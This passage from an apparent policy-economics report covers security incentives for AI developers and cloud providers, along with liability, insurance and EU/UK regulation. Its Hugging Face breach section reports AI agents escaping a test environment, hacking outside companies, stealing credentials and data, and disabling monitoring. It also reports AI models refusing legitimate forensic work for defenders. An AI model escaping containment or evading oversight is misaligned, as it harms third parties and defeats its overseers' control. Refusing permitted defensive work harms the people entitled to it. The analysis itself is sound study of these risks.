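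Outsiders have even more at stake. Suppose each developer with ordinary security exposes them to an expected loss of $20 billion, and strict security reduces that to $4 billion. If one developer tightens its security alone, the net gain is $19 billion, but that developer loses $12 billion while its rival gains $15 billion and outsiders gain $16 billion.

Even that total may be too optimistic. If the two models are almost equally good, a thief who cannot steal one may steal the other, and outsiders will be hardly any safer. The least protected leading developer then determines how easily a thief can get a leading model. A company's caution helps outsiders most when the company is far ahead of the others, which is also when slowing down least endangers its lead.

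Mogull, by contrast, expects customers to leave a cloud provider that has a serious breach. The fear of losing business can encourage security when customers are able to recognize and punish a failure, which they can't do if a theft stays secret for years. It can discourage security when customers mainly notice delays.

### A model of safety spending in an AI supply chain

Customers might also pay a developer for a safer product. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies this incentive for everyday accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving a customer bad legal advice. In the paper's setup, one developer supplies a model to several competing firms. When accidents happen, the firms lose reputation or pay fines, and the developer is not liable.

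The developer first decides how much data to collect for safety training. It then negotiates a fee with each firm, and the firms add safety data of their own before deciding how much to sell. A firm's cost for each unit it sells, apart from the fee, is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where k is the firm's own safety data and n is the developer's. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a, while b measures how much accidents cost and β how quickly more data reduces them. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's data suit a firm's work less well than the firm's own. Tsoy notes that this formula has the same mathematical form as one of Gordon and Loeb's.

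Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, whose losses offset part of its gain. If β is 1 and ten firms sell products halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm aims for twice as much safety data as would maximize the industry's profit. When consumers' benefits from cheaper products are also counted, the firms exceed the best level by only about 3%. That comparison leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers, so the firms may be investing too little.

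The developer has the opposite problem. Its safety data help every firm, but it recovers only part of the benefit in fees. Suppose it charges a flat subscription and gets half the gain in each negotiation. Ten firms each want a total of 8 units of safety data, every unit costs 1, and n units from the developer are worth √n units of a firm's own. The developer stops at 6.25 units, which are worth 2.5 to each firm, so each firm adds 5.5. The cheapest way to reach the same total is for the developer to supply 25 units and each firm to add 3. The industry therefore spends about 60 instead of 54. (The model starts with one of the developer's units for free.)

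In this example, the developer's low investment wastes money without making the model less safe, because the firms make up the difference. They could not make up for weak protection against weight theft, because a travel agency that can train its chatbot to refuse legal questions still has no way to guard the developer's data center. If the developer recovers only half the value of better security, its customers therefore get less security.

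Fees also reflect only what customers would pay for. A travel agency might pay more to keep its customers' conversations private, but it loses nothing when a foreign intelligence agency copies the model's weights. Tsoy's argument therefore applies better to leaked conversations than to stolen models. Even for conversations, customers would need to know, before agreeing on a fee, how much the developer had invested in security, and buyers of cloud services often can't tell.

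Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. The main analysis also assumes a single developer, so it does not cover a race between several. In this analysis, perfectly enforced minimum standards raise safety when they exceed what the market would provide, but very strict standards could lead firms to stop using the AI model or the developer to leave the market.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack in a closed environment, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full abilities. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and, for most of the activity, a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI's technical report describes how they got out through previously unknown flaws in software from another company, JFrog. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test and broke into part of its systems between July 11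 and July 13.

The agents ran commands on 41 of the systems that process datasets for Hugging Face. They downloaded four private code repositories, obtained credentials for several of the company's other services, and copied some private data, including a file from a user's account. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16 before the company knew who was responsible, reported no evidence that the intruder had altered public models or datasets.

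One agent used an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, as a base for the attack. The customer had left the application open to the internet without a login. The agent took control of the customer's container, but Modal says its platform and isolation were not compromised. Modal's barriers therefore seem to have protected its other customers, but this customer's mistake helped the agents harm a company outside Modal's cloud. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents entered four accounts on four services in all.

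Several parties' weaknesses contributed, and the costs did not fall in proportion to them.

| Party | Weakness | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Failed to contain its agents | Investigation, rebuilding systems, stopping work on a model |
| JFrog | Flaws in its software | Fixing the flaws |
| Modal's customer | An application with no login | Temporary loss of control over its container |
| Some Hugging Face users | Credentials exposed online | Replacing them |
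| Hugging Face | Flaws in how it processed datasets | Investigation, repairs, stolen code and data |

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, OpenAI shut down a shared system after finding that agents had taken control of it. It resumed hacking tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

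Stopping the tests would have delayed OpenAI's research, while much of the benefit would have gone to Hugging Face. The same split leads cloud providers to underinvest in security, but OpenAI's account does not show that its staff weighed the decision this way. The company says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not recognize the significance of the agents' communication with one another. Poor coordination may explain the delay in stopping the tests better than a calculation about who would gain or lose.

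Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, hired outside forensic specialists, and reported the breach to law enforcement. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on July 20, a day after one of its tools raised another alert, and disclosed their role on July 21. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and two AI research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behavior.

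The safeguards on commercial AI models added to Hugging Face's difficulties. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, but Anthropic's models refused much of the work, according to Forlini, because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Safeguards that protect outsiders from misuse can therefore hinder other outsiders trying to defend themselves.

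Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the agents' full records and for $100 million worth of computing power that Hugging Face's community could use to build defenses. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by July 27, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). Delangue was asking for a contribution to future security, so the $100 million doesn't measure what Hugging Face lost. OpenAI's technical report later met part of the demand for openness, but it gives a narrative account rather than the full records.

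The breach also harmed OpenAI, which stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it on July 25. An advocacy group sued the company in September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), and California sued in November. But OpenAI says the breach did not affect its customers' data or interrupt its products, so customers had less reason to leave than if their own records had leaked.

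*AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, escaped internal testing and hacked companies. Better protection against theft might not have prevented these cases, because the agents started inside the developers' own systems. RAND's levels rate protection against the theft of weights, so a high rating would not show that a developer can contain its models.

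### Whether strong security is affordable

Brundage uses the term "security doomers" for people who think developers can't stop the most capable states, or could do so only by slowing research too much. He considers this view reasonable but disagrees with it. Attackers have broken into heavily guarded targets, as in Stuxnet, the operation that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant and reportedly cost about $1 billion. Some traditional precautions would also be self-defeating for American AI companies. If they required every employee to have a government security clearance, they would lose many of the foreign researchers they depend on.

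The argument against strict security is strongest when the security is meant to preserve a lead over a rival state. Suppose a country's developers are six months ahead, and there is a 50% chance this year of a theft that would eliminate the lead. If strict security cut that chance to 10%, it would preserve an average of 2.4 months of the lead. Slowing research by 10% would reduce the lead by 1.2 months over the year, so the security would still be worthwhile, but slowing it by 50% would reduce the lead by six months, as much as the theft itself. The break-even point is a slowdown of 20%.

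That point depends on how much a thief would gain. If a stolen copy eliminated only half the lead, perhaps because the thief lacked chips, strict security would be worthwhile only if it slowed research by less than 10%. The calculation also leaves out misuse. A country might accept a larger slowdown to keep terrorists from getting a model that could help them, even if that did nothing for its lead.

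Brundage agrees that companies can't afford to protect everything on their own. He recommends concentrating on the weights of the most important models, because researchers often change employers and take their ideas with them. Weights fill several terabytes, and hardly anyone needs direct access to the files, so a developer can restrict how the weights leave a data center while customers continue to use the model. Organizations already protect some extremely valuable secrets that are in constant use, such as the keys that secure internet shopping.

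One objection is that a rival can, without stealing the weights, train its own model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. Brundage replies that distilled models have not always matched the originals, so some attackers will still want the weights. His example is from early 2025. The better distillation gets, the less a developer gains by guarding the weights alone.

He also argues that developers and governments can share the cost. Suppose a tool that lets researchers use a model without being able to copy it would cost $300 million to develop and save each of five developers $100 million in lost research time. No developer would pay for it alone, although it would be worth $500 million to the five together. If governments or a group of developers funded it, each company could use it without falling behind the others. The tool would make strict security less expensive,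 so a developer would give up less profit by adopting it first. In the race example, a developer that adopts strict security alone loses $15 billion in profit to its rival. It would adopt strict security if that loss were less than $3 billion.

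## Liability, contracts and insurance

Shared tools can make security cheaper for a developer or cloud provider. Making the company pay for the harm its failures cause can also change its decisions about security. Courts can impose damages and fines, and customers can hold the company liable through contracts. Insurance spreads the resulting costs and can reward careful companies with lower premiums.

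### How much a transfer changes the decision

In the Gordon–Loeb example, a provider with a potential loss of $400,000 spends $60,000 on security, although outsiders could lose another $3.6 million. If a law made the provider repay half of the outsiders' losses, its own potential loss would rise to $2.2 million, and its best spending would be (√(0.00001 × 0.64 × 2,200,000) − 1) / 0.00001, or about $275,000.

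The last column of the table shows the fall in everyone's total costs (security spending plus expected losses) as a share of the largest possible fall.

| Share of outside losses the provider repays | Provider's spending | Breach probability | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | 40% | 0% |
| 10% | $121,000 | 29% | 51% |
| 50% | $275,000 | 17% | 94% |
| 100% | $406,000 | 13% | 100% |

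Repaying a tenth of victims' losses achieves half of the possible saving, because the first dollars spent on extra security reduce the risk most. A liability rule can therefore achieve much of the saving even if many victims never claim or courts underestimate their losses.

The provider would want to raise its prices. When it repays half of the outside losses, its expected costs, including the compensation, rise by about $430,000. But outsiders' expected losses, after compensation, fall by about $1.13 million, so as a group they would still be about $700,000 better off if they paid the whole increase through higher prices.

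### Which party should pay

When several companies can prevent the same failure, the effect of liability depends on which of them has to pay. Varian worked out this effect for total-effort security, where safety depends on the sum of everyone's work, and for weakest-link security, where it depends on whoever does the least.

Suppose security depends on the companies' total effort, x, and company 1 has the lowest cost per unit of effort, c₁. Company 1 values a secure system at v₁, and company 2 values it at v₂. P(x) is the probability that the system stays secure, and P′(x) is the increase in that probability from one more unit of effort. On its own, company 1 adds effort until v₁P′(x) = c₁. The best level for the two companies together is where (v₁ + v₂)P′(x) = c₁.

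A fine of v₂ on company 1 whenever the system fails closes this gap. Its expected payoff becomes v₁P(x) − v₂[1 − P(x)] − c₁x, which is greatest when (v₁ + v₂)P′(x) = c₁. (Varian's formula has a plus sign before the fine, but the result he derives from it requires a minus.)

In the earlier example, three companies each value a secure system at 10. Two of them pay 1 per unit of effort, and the third, a small GPU cloud, pays 4. A fine of 20 on one of the low-cost companies raises the probability of security from 0.90 to 0.967, the best level for the group. The same fine on the small GPU cloud has no effect, because even with the fine, its effort is worthwhile only until the probability reaches 0.87, and the other companies' effort already brings it to 0.90.

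Strict liability makes a company pay its victims however careful it was. Making the wrong company liable can do harm, because a victim who expects full compensation has no reason to take care. If the small GPU cloud had to compensate the other two in full, those two would stop working on security. The probability would fall from 0.90 to 0.87, and the group's spending on effort would rise from 2.3 to about 8.

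Lawyers and economists call the party that should pay the "least-cost avoider". In the earlier example of a dangerous default setting, this is the provider, even if the tenants are liable under the contract.

Under weakest-link security, the lowest effort by any company determines everyone's safety, and strict liability fails whichever company is liable. For example, a company that would receive 10 in compensation after a failure gets 10 whether or not the system works, so it makes no effort. The liable company can't make up for this, so the system in this example is certain to fail.

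Varian's solution is a negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it took less care than a court requires. The court sets the standard at the best level for the group, which in the example is 1.61 units of effort each and gives a 0.80 probability that the system works. If the other two companies meet the standard, the small GPU cloud gets a net benefit of 1.6 by meeting it too. If it falls short, it owes the others 20 whenever the system fails, which leaves it with a net loss, so it complies. The others comply for the same reason, and none can rely on compensation, because companies that have met the standard owe nothing. Each company also knows from the standard what to expect of the rest, which helps with the coordination problem in weakest-link groups.

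A court needs more information to apply negligence than strict liability, because it has to know what protection costs and what it achieves. If the court required 2.3 units in the example, the small GPU cloud would lose money even if it complied, and might close. If the standard is too low, companies have no reason to exceed it. Strict liability avoids this problem because the company itself compares the cost of protection with the harm.

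A fine paid to the government does not make victims less careful, since they receive none of it. Britain's financial regulator fined Tesco Bank £16.4 million after an attack that affected 8,261 accounts, or almost £2,000 per account. But such a fine leaves victims to recover their losses in some other way.

### Compensating banks or their depositors

A cloud provider can owe compensation to its tenant or to the tenant's own customers. *Cyber Security and Cloud Outsourcing of Payments* (Ciet and Verdier, 2022) compares these two arrangements in a model where competing banks use one provider to run their payment systems. Some depositors consider security when they choose a bank, while "naive" depositors ignore it.

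Better security makes the provider's service worth more to the banks, so the provider can charge them a higher fee. It therefore takes the banks' losses into account even if it isn't liable for them. The banks can likewise charge more to depositors who care about security. Nobody pays extra to protect the naive depositors, so the provider ignores their losses.

Suppose an incident costs the bank 10 and the depositor 40 per account, and half the depositors are naive. The model's formulas then give the following results.

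| Compensation the provider owes per account | Loss the provider takes into account | Loss the bank takes into account |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 30 |
| 10 to the bank | 30 | 20 |
| 10 to the depositor | 35 | 25 |
| 40 to the depositor | 50 | 10 |

Paying the bank does not make the provider more careful. The provider owes 10 more after an incident, but the bank will pay a correspondingly higher fee for the promise. The bank becomes less careful because it has less to lose. Paying depositors does make the provider more careful, and full compensation leads it to count the entire loss of 50. The bank also takes less care when depositors are paid, so the overall effect depends on how much of the work each side does. But for any given sum, paying depositors is better for security than paying the bank.

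This result assumes that banks know how secure the provider is before they agree on a fee, but tenants of GPU clouds usually don't have this information. If tenants can't see how secure a provider is, it can't charge them for better security and has little reason to consider their losses. A duty to compensate tenants would then improve its incentives too.

Ciet and Verdier also assume at first that the provider reports every incident. If it can conceal some incidents, greater liability gives it more reason to hide them. Concealment increases the damage, because nobody else can respond, and makes compensation less likely. The banks may even benefit, since they do not have to compensate depositors for undiscovered incidents. In the model, more liability can therefore sometimes reduce the provider's spending on security.

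In a January 2024 revision, Ciet and Verdier focus less on comparing banks with depositors and look for rules that would lead every company to invest the ideal amount. Strict liability can achieve this only if the provider also receives a subsidy. Banks in the model invest too little, and the payments needed to correct this also raise the incident costs that the provider takes into account through its fee. Without a subsidy, the provider would then invest too much.

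The same analysis also covers a version of the shared responsibility model in which each company pays only for incidents in its own part of the system. Banks then invest more than under joint liability, because the provider no longer compensates anyone for the banks' failures. The provider invests less. Overall security improves if most depositors pay attention to it, the banks owe little compensation and the provider owes a lot. A regulator would also need at least a limited audit to find out where each incident began.

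### What contracts leave with the tenant

In the United States, a cloud tenant that owns data is generally liable for a breach even if the provider's poor security caused it, according to Ciet and Verdier. Health care is an exception, because federal law also makes the provider holding the data directly liable. The tenant often pays first, and whether it can recover the money from the provider depends largely on their contract.

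The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright wrote in *data and cybersecurity* in July 2025 that most of the incidents its cyber team handles begin at the customer's service provider. Its cases are not a random sample, they involve many kinds of provider, and the firm sells advice on contracts. Still, its experience is a reason to doubt that Gartner's forecast that customers would be at fault for nearly all cloud failures holds for the cases that reach lawyers.

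Four kinds of contract term determine how much a tenant can recover. Suppose the start-up that rents eight chips for about $140,000 a year has a breach that costs it $3 million, of which $2.5 million is lost sales.

| Term | How it works | Effect on the start-up's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Service credit | Discounts future bills when the service is unavailable for too long | Pays nothing if a thief copies data without interrupting the service |
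| Exclusion of indirect losses | Rules out claims for losses such as missed sales | Reduces the claim to $500,000 |
| Liability cap | Limits the provider's total payment, for example to one year's fees | Reduces the payment to $140,000 |
| Exception for data breaches | Sets a higher cap, or none, for this kind of loss | Raises the payment to $420,000 if the higher cap is three years' fees |

With the ordinary cap, the provider pays less than 5% of the loss. The cap also weakens the provider's incentive to contain a breach, because once an intruder has done $140,000 of damage to this tenant, the provider owes nothing more even if the damage grows to $3 million.

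Capped liability still gives the provider some incentive to spend on security. In the Gordon–Loeb example, a successful attack costs the provider $800,000 and outsiders $7.2 million. If the caps in its contracts add up to $400,000, the provider will spend about $96,000 on security, more than the $60,000 it would spend with no liability but far less than the $406,000 that would be best for the provider and outsiders combined.

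Providers have a reasonable argument for liability caps. They often don't know what a tenant keeps on a server, and two tenants who pay the same rent may face very different losses. Suppose each has a 1% annual risk of a breach, which would cost one $10,000 and the other $10 million. Full compensation would cost the provider an average of $100 a year for the first and $100,000 for the second. If the provider had to charge both the same price, the first tenant would pay about $50,000 a year for protection worth $100, and would leave. A cap keeps the basic service cheap and lets tenants with more at stake negotiate a higher cap.

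Only large tenants can negotiate a higher cap on the provider's liability. A hospital's patients cannot ask for one because they have no contract with the provider. In the January 2024 version of Ciet and Verdier's model, penalties chosen by the provider lead to too little security because the provider does not count all of society's losses.

According to the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2026), financial rules in some countries require cloud contracts to give banks the right to audit the provider, access information and leave. These rights help a bank discover poor security and prove its case after a breach, but they do not by themselves increase what the provider owes.

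Some industries also arrange for companies to compensate each other after an incident. Such payments are common in card payment systems, according to Ciet and Verdier, and the payment company Heartland paid banks $60 million after a breach. A similar arrangement among cloud companies could cover losses that pass along a chain of suppliers.

### California's case against OpenAI

A victim that never signed a contract, such as Hugging Face, can't rely on one. On November 16, 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents.

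The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that people and organizations using the internet should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This is much like the economists' case about externalities. The complaint also alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight.

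The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. It is also suing for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warnings and broke its own policies. Although neither claim is an ordinary negligence claim by a victim, a negligence case would use similar evidence.

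According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger, the return of improperly obtained money, and the surrender of any profits from the violations. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

The size of that penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Counting 80 incidents once against each defendant would make the penalty $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. Counting one misleading statement to each of a million users would make it $5 billion. Profits may be equally hard to calculate, because OpenAI never planned to sell the research model responsible for most of the activity in July.

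The case may not compensate Hugging Face for its investigation and repairs, because returning money that OpenAI improperly obtained is different from paying for damage it caused. However, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes the request more broadly, as restoring money that people and organizations lost because of OpenAI's practices. A court order could prevent future harm under either reading.

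An attorney general can also sue on behalf of all victims at once. This is an advantage over private claims when most victims lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer, as in Amazon's 2025 outage.

OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press article *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The fact that other labs have the same problem does not show that OpenAI took enough care, but it matters for the remedy, because an order that slows only OpenAI could help less careful competitors.

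In a newsletter on November 22, Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By then, it appeared that OpenAI had not formally answered the lawsuit and no court had ruled on it, so the allegations remain unproven.

### Secrecy, missing proof and bankruptcy

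The California case also shows how liability affects what companies disclose. The complaint cites OpenAI's own reports about agents that disabled monitoring, and other developers may conclude that publishing such reports increases their legal risk. But the complaint also criticizes OpenAI for secrecy, alleging that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 incidents.

Suppose a provider would owe $10 million if it disclosed a breach. Hiding the breach would cost $1 million and carry a 30% chance of discovery, after which the provider would still owe the $10 million. The expected cost of hiding is therefore $4 million, which is $6 million less than the cost of disclosing. An extra penalty for concealment, paid only if the breach is discovered, would have to exceed $20 million to make disclosure cheaper. Brazil's central bank decided in 2023 to penalize banks that do not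 report incidents in its payment system, Pix, according to Ciet and Verdier. They also cite a study of 276 incidents from 2010 to 2015, which estimated that firms tended to hide an attack when investors thought the chance of one was below 40%.

Even an honest investigation may not establish who caused a loss. Suppose patients' records leak from a chain of four companies, each equally likely to be responsible. If a court requires proof that one company was more likely than not to blame, none of them has to pay.

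Splitting the bill equally compensates the patients but gives each company little incentive to reduce its risk. If each company has a 1% annual chance of causing a $1 million loss, a company that halves its risk prevents expected losses of $5,000 a year, but its own expected payments fall by only $1,250 because it pays a quarter of the bill. Charging every company the full $1 million would restore the incentive, but it would collect four times the actual loss and punish three companies that did nothing wrong.

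Courts could also increase damages to make up for cases that victims can't prove. If victims succeed after one breach in four, quadruple damages cost the provider as much on average as full compensation after every breach. But larger damages also give providers more reason to conceal breaches and make them more likely to go bankrupt.

Bankruptcy limits every kind of liability. The earlier provider with one shared key was worth $20 million and could not pay the original $100 million in damages, so doubling them would have no effect on it. One answer is to require providers to carry enough insurance to cover such a loss, so that they pay an annual premium instead of facing a bill they cannot pay.

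### What insurers can price

Insurance works best when many customers face similar, separate risks and the insurer can tell which customers are careful. Insurers can easily check some security measures. In an interview in *Data center cyber risk is running ahead of most policies* (Rosanes, 2026), Karen Kutger of the insurance wholesaler Novatae Risk Group says that security controls cause premiums to differ by as much as 35% between comparable data centers. For example, insurers want a second login step on all remote access, and they scan applicants' systems from outside.

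A discount of that size could change some security decisions. If a set of controls would cut a data center's premium from $400,000 to $260,000, the data center would save money as long as the controls cost less than $140,000 a year. But 35% is one wholesaler's estimate of the largest difference. It suggests that insurers expect careful companies to make fewer claims, but it isn't evidence that insured companies suffer fewer breaches.

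Premiums reflect only the losses that insurers have to pay. If a contract or the law prevents patients from recovering their losses from a provider, the provider's insurer has no reason to charge for the risk to patients. Insurance can therefore pass on the incentives that liability creates but can't replace liability.

When the insurer can't see how careful a customer is, insurance creates moral hazard. In the Gordon–Loeb example, if a fixed-premium policy covers half of the provider's potential $400,000 loss, the provider will cut its security spending from $60,000 to about $13,000. If the policy covers three-quarters, it will spend nothing extra.

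An insurer would have difficulty detecting many of the failures at GPU clouds. A scan from the internet may find an exposed login page, but SemiAnalysis's testers had to be inside a cluster to see other tenants' machines. An insurer could pay for a similar test, though this would be expensive for a small policy.

Insurers also find it hard to correct free riding through premiums. In the earlier game with ten tenants on a network, protection costs 185, and each tenant would lose an average of 690 if nobody bought it. An insurer that covers only one tenant will offer a discount for the claims that the tenant's own protection prevents. If the other nine are unprotected, that discount is only 77, less than the protection costs. An insurer that covers all ten could require them all to buy protection and cut their premiums by more than it costs. Competition between insurers makes this harder, because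 some of the savings from one insurer's requirements go to its rivals.

Losses that happen together are expensive to insure even when everyone can see the risk. Suppose again that each of 1,000 tenants has a 1% chance of losing $100,000, and that an insurer's investors want a 5% annual return on the money it holds in reserve. If the breaches are independent, a reserve of $2 million is enough in more than 99.8% of years. Holding that reserve costs $100 per tenant, so the premium is about $1,100. If one shared key could expose every tenant at once, the insurer needs a reserve of $100 million. Holding it costs $5,000 per tenant, which raises the premium to $6,000, although the average loss is still $1,000.

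A large insurer can use the same reserve for storms, fires and cyberattacks, as long as they don't all happen at once. This lowers premiums, but a large enough attack could exhaust the reserve. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published a scenario in which a major cyberattack cost the world economy $3.5 trillion. Its chairman, Bruce Carnegie-Brown, called cyber risk "too substantial a risk for one sector to face alone", according to Vixio's *Latest Payments News*. Insurers would benefit if governments took on part of this risk, but the limits of insurers' reserves support his claim.

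Insurers can also protect themselves through policy wording. A company needs dependent business interruption cover to insure itself against losses from someone else's outage, such as its cloud provider's. Kutger's team checks every policy to make sure this cover includes catastrophic events as well as ordinary outages. A tenant whose policy excludes catastrophic events is insured only against smaller failures, which it could probably afford.

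United Airlines sought payment from a cyber insurer after the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 disrupted its flights. According to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*, the insurer told a federal court in Illinois that it owes nothing because third parties have already compensated the airline in full. If the insurer is right, whether the outage will make software suppliers more careful depends on who paid. If CrowdStrike paid, part of the loss fell on the company that released the faulty update. If another insurer paid, the loss stays with companies that had no control over the update, unless they can recover it from CrowdStrike or charge CrowdStrike more for its own insurance.

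## Rules, disclosure and stronger isolation

Liability does little to deter a provider that could never pay for the harm it might cause, but a government can still require it to take precautions. The government can also make the provider disclose its failures, which helps tenants choose among providers. Stronger isolation limits the damage that a careless provider or neighboring tenant can do, even if neither changes its behavior.

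### How wrong a minimum standard can be

In the Gordon–Loeb example, the provider spends $60,000 on security, while $406,000 would be best for the provider and outsiders combined. A regulator could require the higher sum, but it would have to guess the right figure. The table's last column again shows the fall in everyone's total costs as a share of the largest possible fall.

| Required spending | Breach probability | Share of the possible saving |
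|---|---|---|
| $60,000 (same as no rule) | 40% | 0% |
| $150,000 | 26% | 65% |
| $406,000 | 13% | 100% |
| $1,000,000 | 6% | 57% |
| $1,500,000 | 4% | 0% |

Any requirement between $60,000 and $1.5 million is better than no rule, so the regulator can make a large mistake and still do some good. The regulator has less room for error when outside losses are small. If outsiders could lose only as much as the provider, a requirement above $220,000 would cost more than it saved.

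Real standards specify security measures rather than an amount to spend, and some of those measures may achieve little. If half of the required $406,000 were spent on paperwork that stopped no attacks, the rule would achieve only 55% of the possible saving.

### The EU's general security law

The European Union's NIS2 directive sets security and reporting duties for companies in critical sectors, including cloud computing and data centers. It defines a cloud service as remote, on-demand access to a pool of computing resources that users share, a definition that covers both rented machines and finished software. GPU clouds appear to fit, as do inference providers that sell model outputs over the internet. A company that rents an entire data center to one AI developer might not, but the directive has a separate category for data center services. That category excludes data centers that a company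 runs for its own use.

The directive generally applies to companies that are at least medium-sized, which under EU rules means at least 50 employees, or both revenue and assets above €10 million. GPU clouds can reach the second threshold with very few staff. A provider that rents out 1,000 chips at $2 an hour all year earns about $17.5 million, and its chips alone are probably worth more than €10 million. A provider with 300 chips at the same rate would earn about $5.3 million and would usually be exempt.

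The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) requires cloud and data center providers to assess their risks, manage software updates, test their security and put security clauses in contracts with direct suppliers. SemiAnalysis found software two years out of date at one GPU cloud, and a provider that followed these rules would have updated it sooner.

The regulation also requires providers to consider the "societal and economic impact" of incidents, which means counting losses to others. But when they choose security measures, they must weigh the cost against the "expected benefit", and the text does not specify whose. A provider that counts only its own benefit can justify spending far less than one that counts everyone's, so the rule's effect depends partly on how supervisors interpret that phrase.

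Some requirements apply only "where appropriate", and a provider that skips one has to document its reasons. Small companies can also substitute other measures, such as monitoring employees more closely when there are too few to divide sensitive tasks among them. This spares small providers some pointless expense, but a supervisor has to judge whether each explanation is honest.

Authorities can inspect the largest providers at any time but generally act against medium-sized ones only after seeing evidence of a violation. Many of the flaws SemiAnalysis found were visible only to a tenant inside the cluster, so a medium-sized GPU cloud with such flaws could avoid an inspection until after a breach.

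National governments also have to turn the directive into law, and many have been slow. In July 2026, the European Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's top court for being more than 20 months late, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. The court can impose fines, but countries usually pass the missing law before it rules. Ireland expected to finish by the end of 2026.

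One country's delay can weaken the rules for cloud customers across the EU, because a single country has the main responsibility for supervising each cloud provider. This is normally the country where the provider makes most of its cybersecurity decisions. If the provider makes those decisions outside the EU, responsibility falls to the country where it carries out its cybersecurity operations or, failing that, where it has the most employees. A French hospital may therefore depend on an Irish supervisor to check its provider.

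### Supervising suppliers to banks and governments

Financial regulators have gone further by supervising some technology companies directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets three EU financial regulators name suppliers whose failure could harm the financial system. In November 2025 they named 19, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). EIOPA's *European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes a selection process that began with data on which suppliers financial companies use.

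The list published by PwC Legal includes no specialist GPU cloud or AI developer. That could change. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a meeting in Paris on December 2, 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to come under direct supervision. Regulators could still overlook a GPU cloud that serves banks only through an inference provider.

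The regulators have limited power over the listed companies. They can demand information, carry out inspections and recommend changes. They can fine a supplier for refusing to cooperate, but not for poor security itself. The fine is up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide revenue for each day, for up to six months. That adds up to at most about 0.5% of a year's revenue. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks stop using the supplier, but banks can't easily leave a hyperscaler.

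*Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control the regulators will have over cloud providers. The Dora list names the EU subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but engineers at the American parent companies make many of the decisions that affect European customers.

Suppliers cause a substantial minority of the failures that financial companies report. The first annual DORA report attributed a third of technology failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). The European Central Bank put the share at about one in five for cyber incidents at euro area banks (EconoTimes, 2026, *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks*). The figures cover different companies and kinds of incident, and both count incidents, not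 damage. They may therefore understate the importance of suppliers, whose failures can hit many banks at once.

Britain has a similar system for finance. In November 2026 the Treasury added five companies, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, to its list of critical suppliers, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Three regulators oversee them jointly.

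British security regulations from 2018 cover all but the smallest cloud providers and define cloud computing broadly enough to include GPU clouds. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would extend these rules to large data centers and companies that manage other firms' computers. It would also raise the maximum fine to £17 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and let regulators designate critical suppliers in any covered sector.

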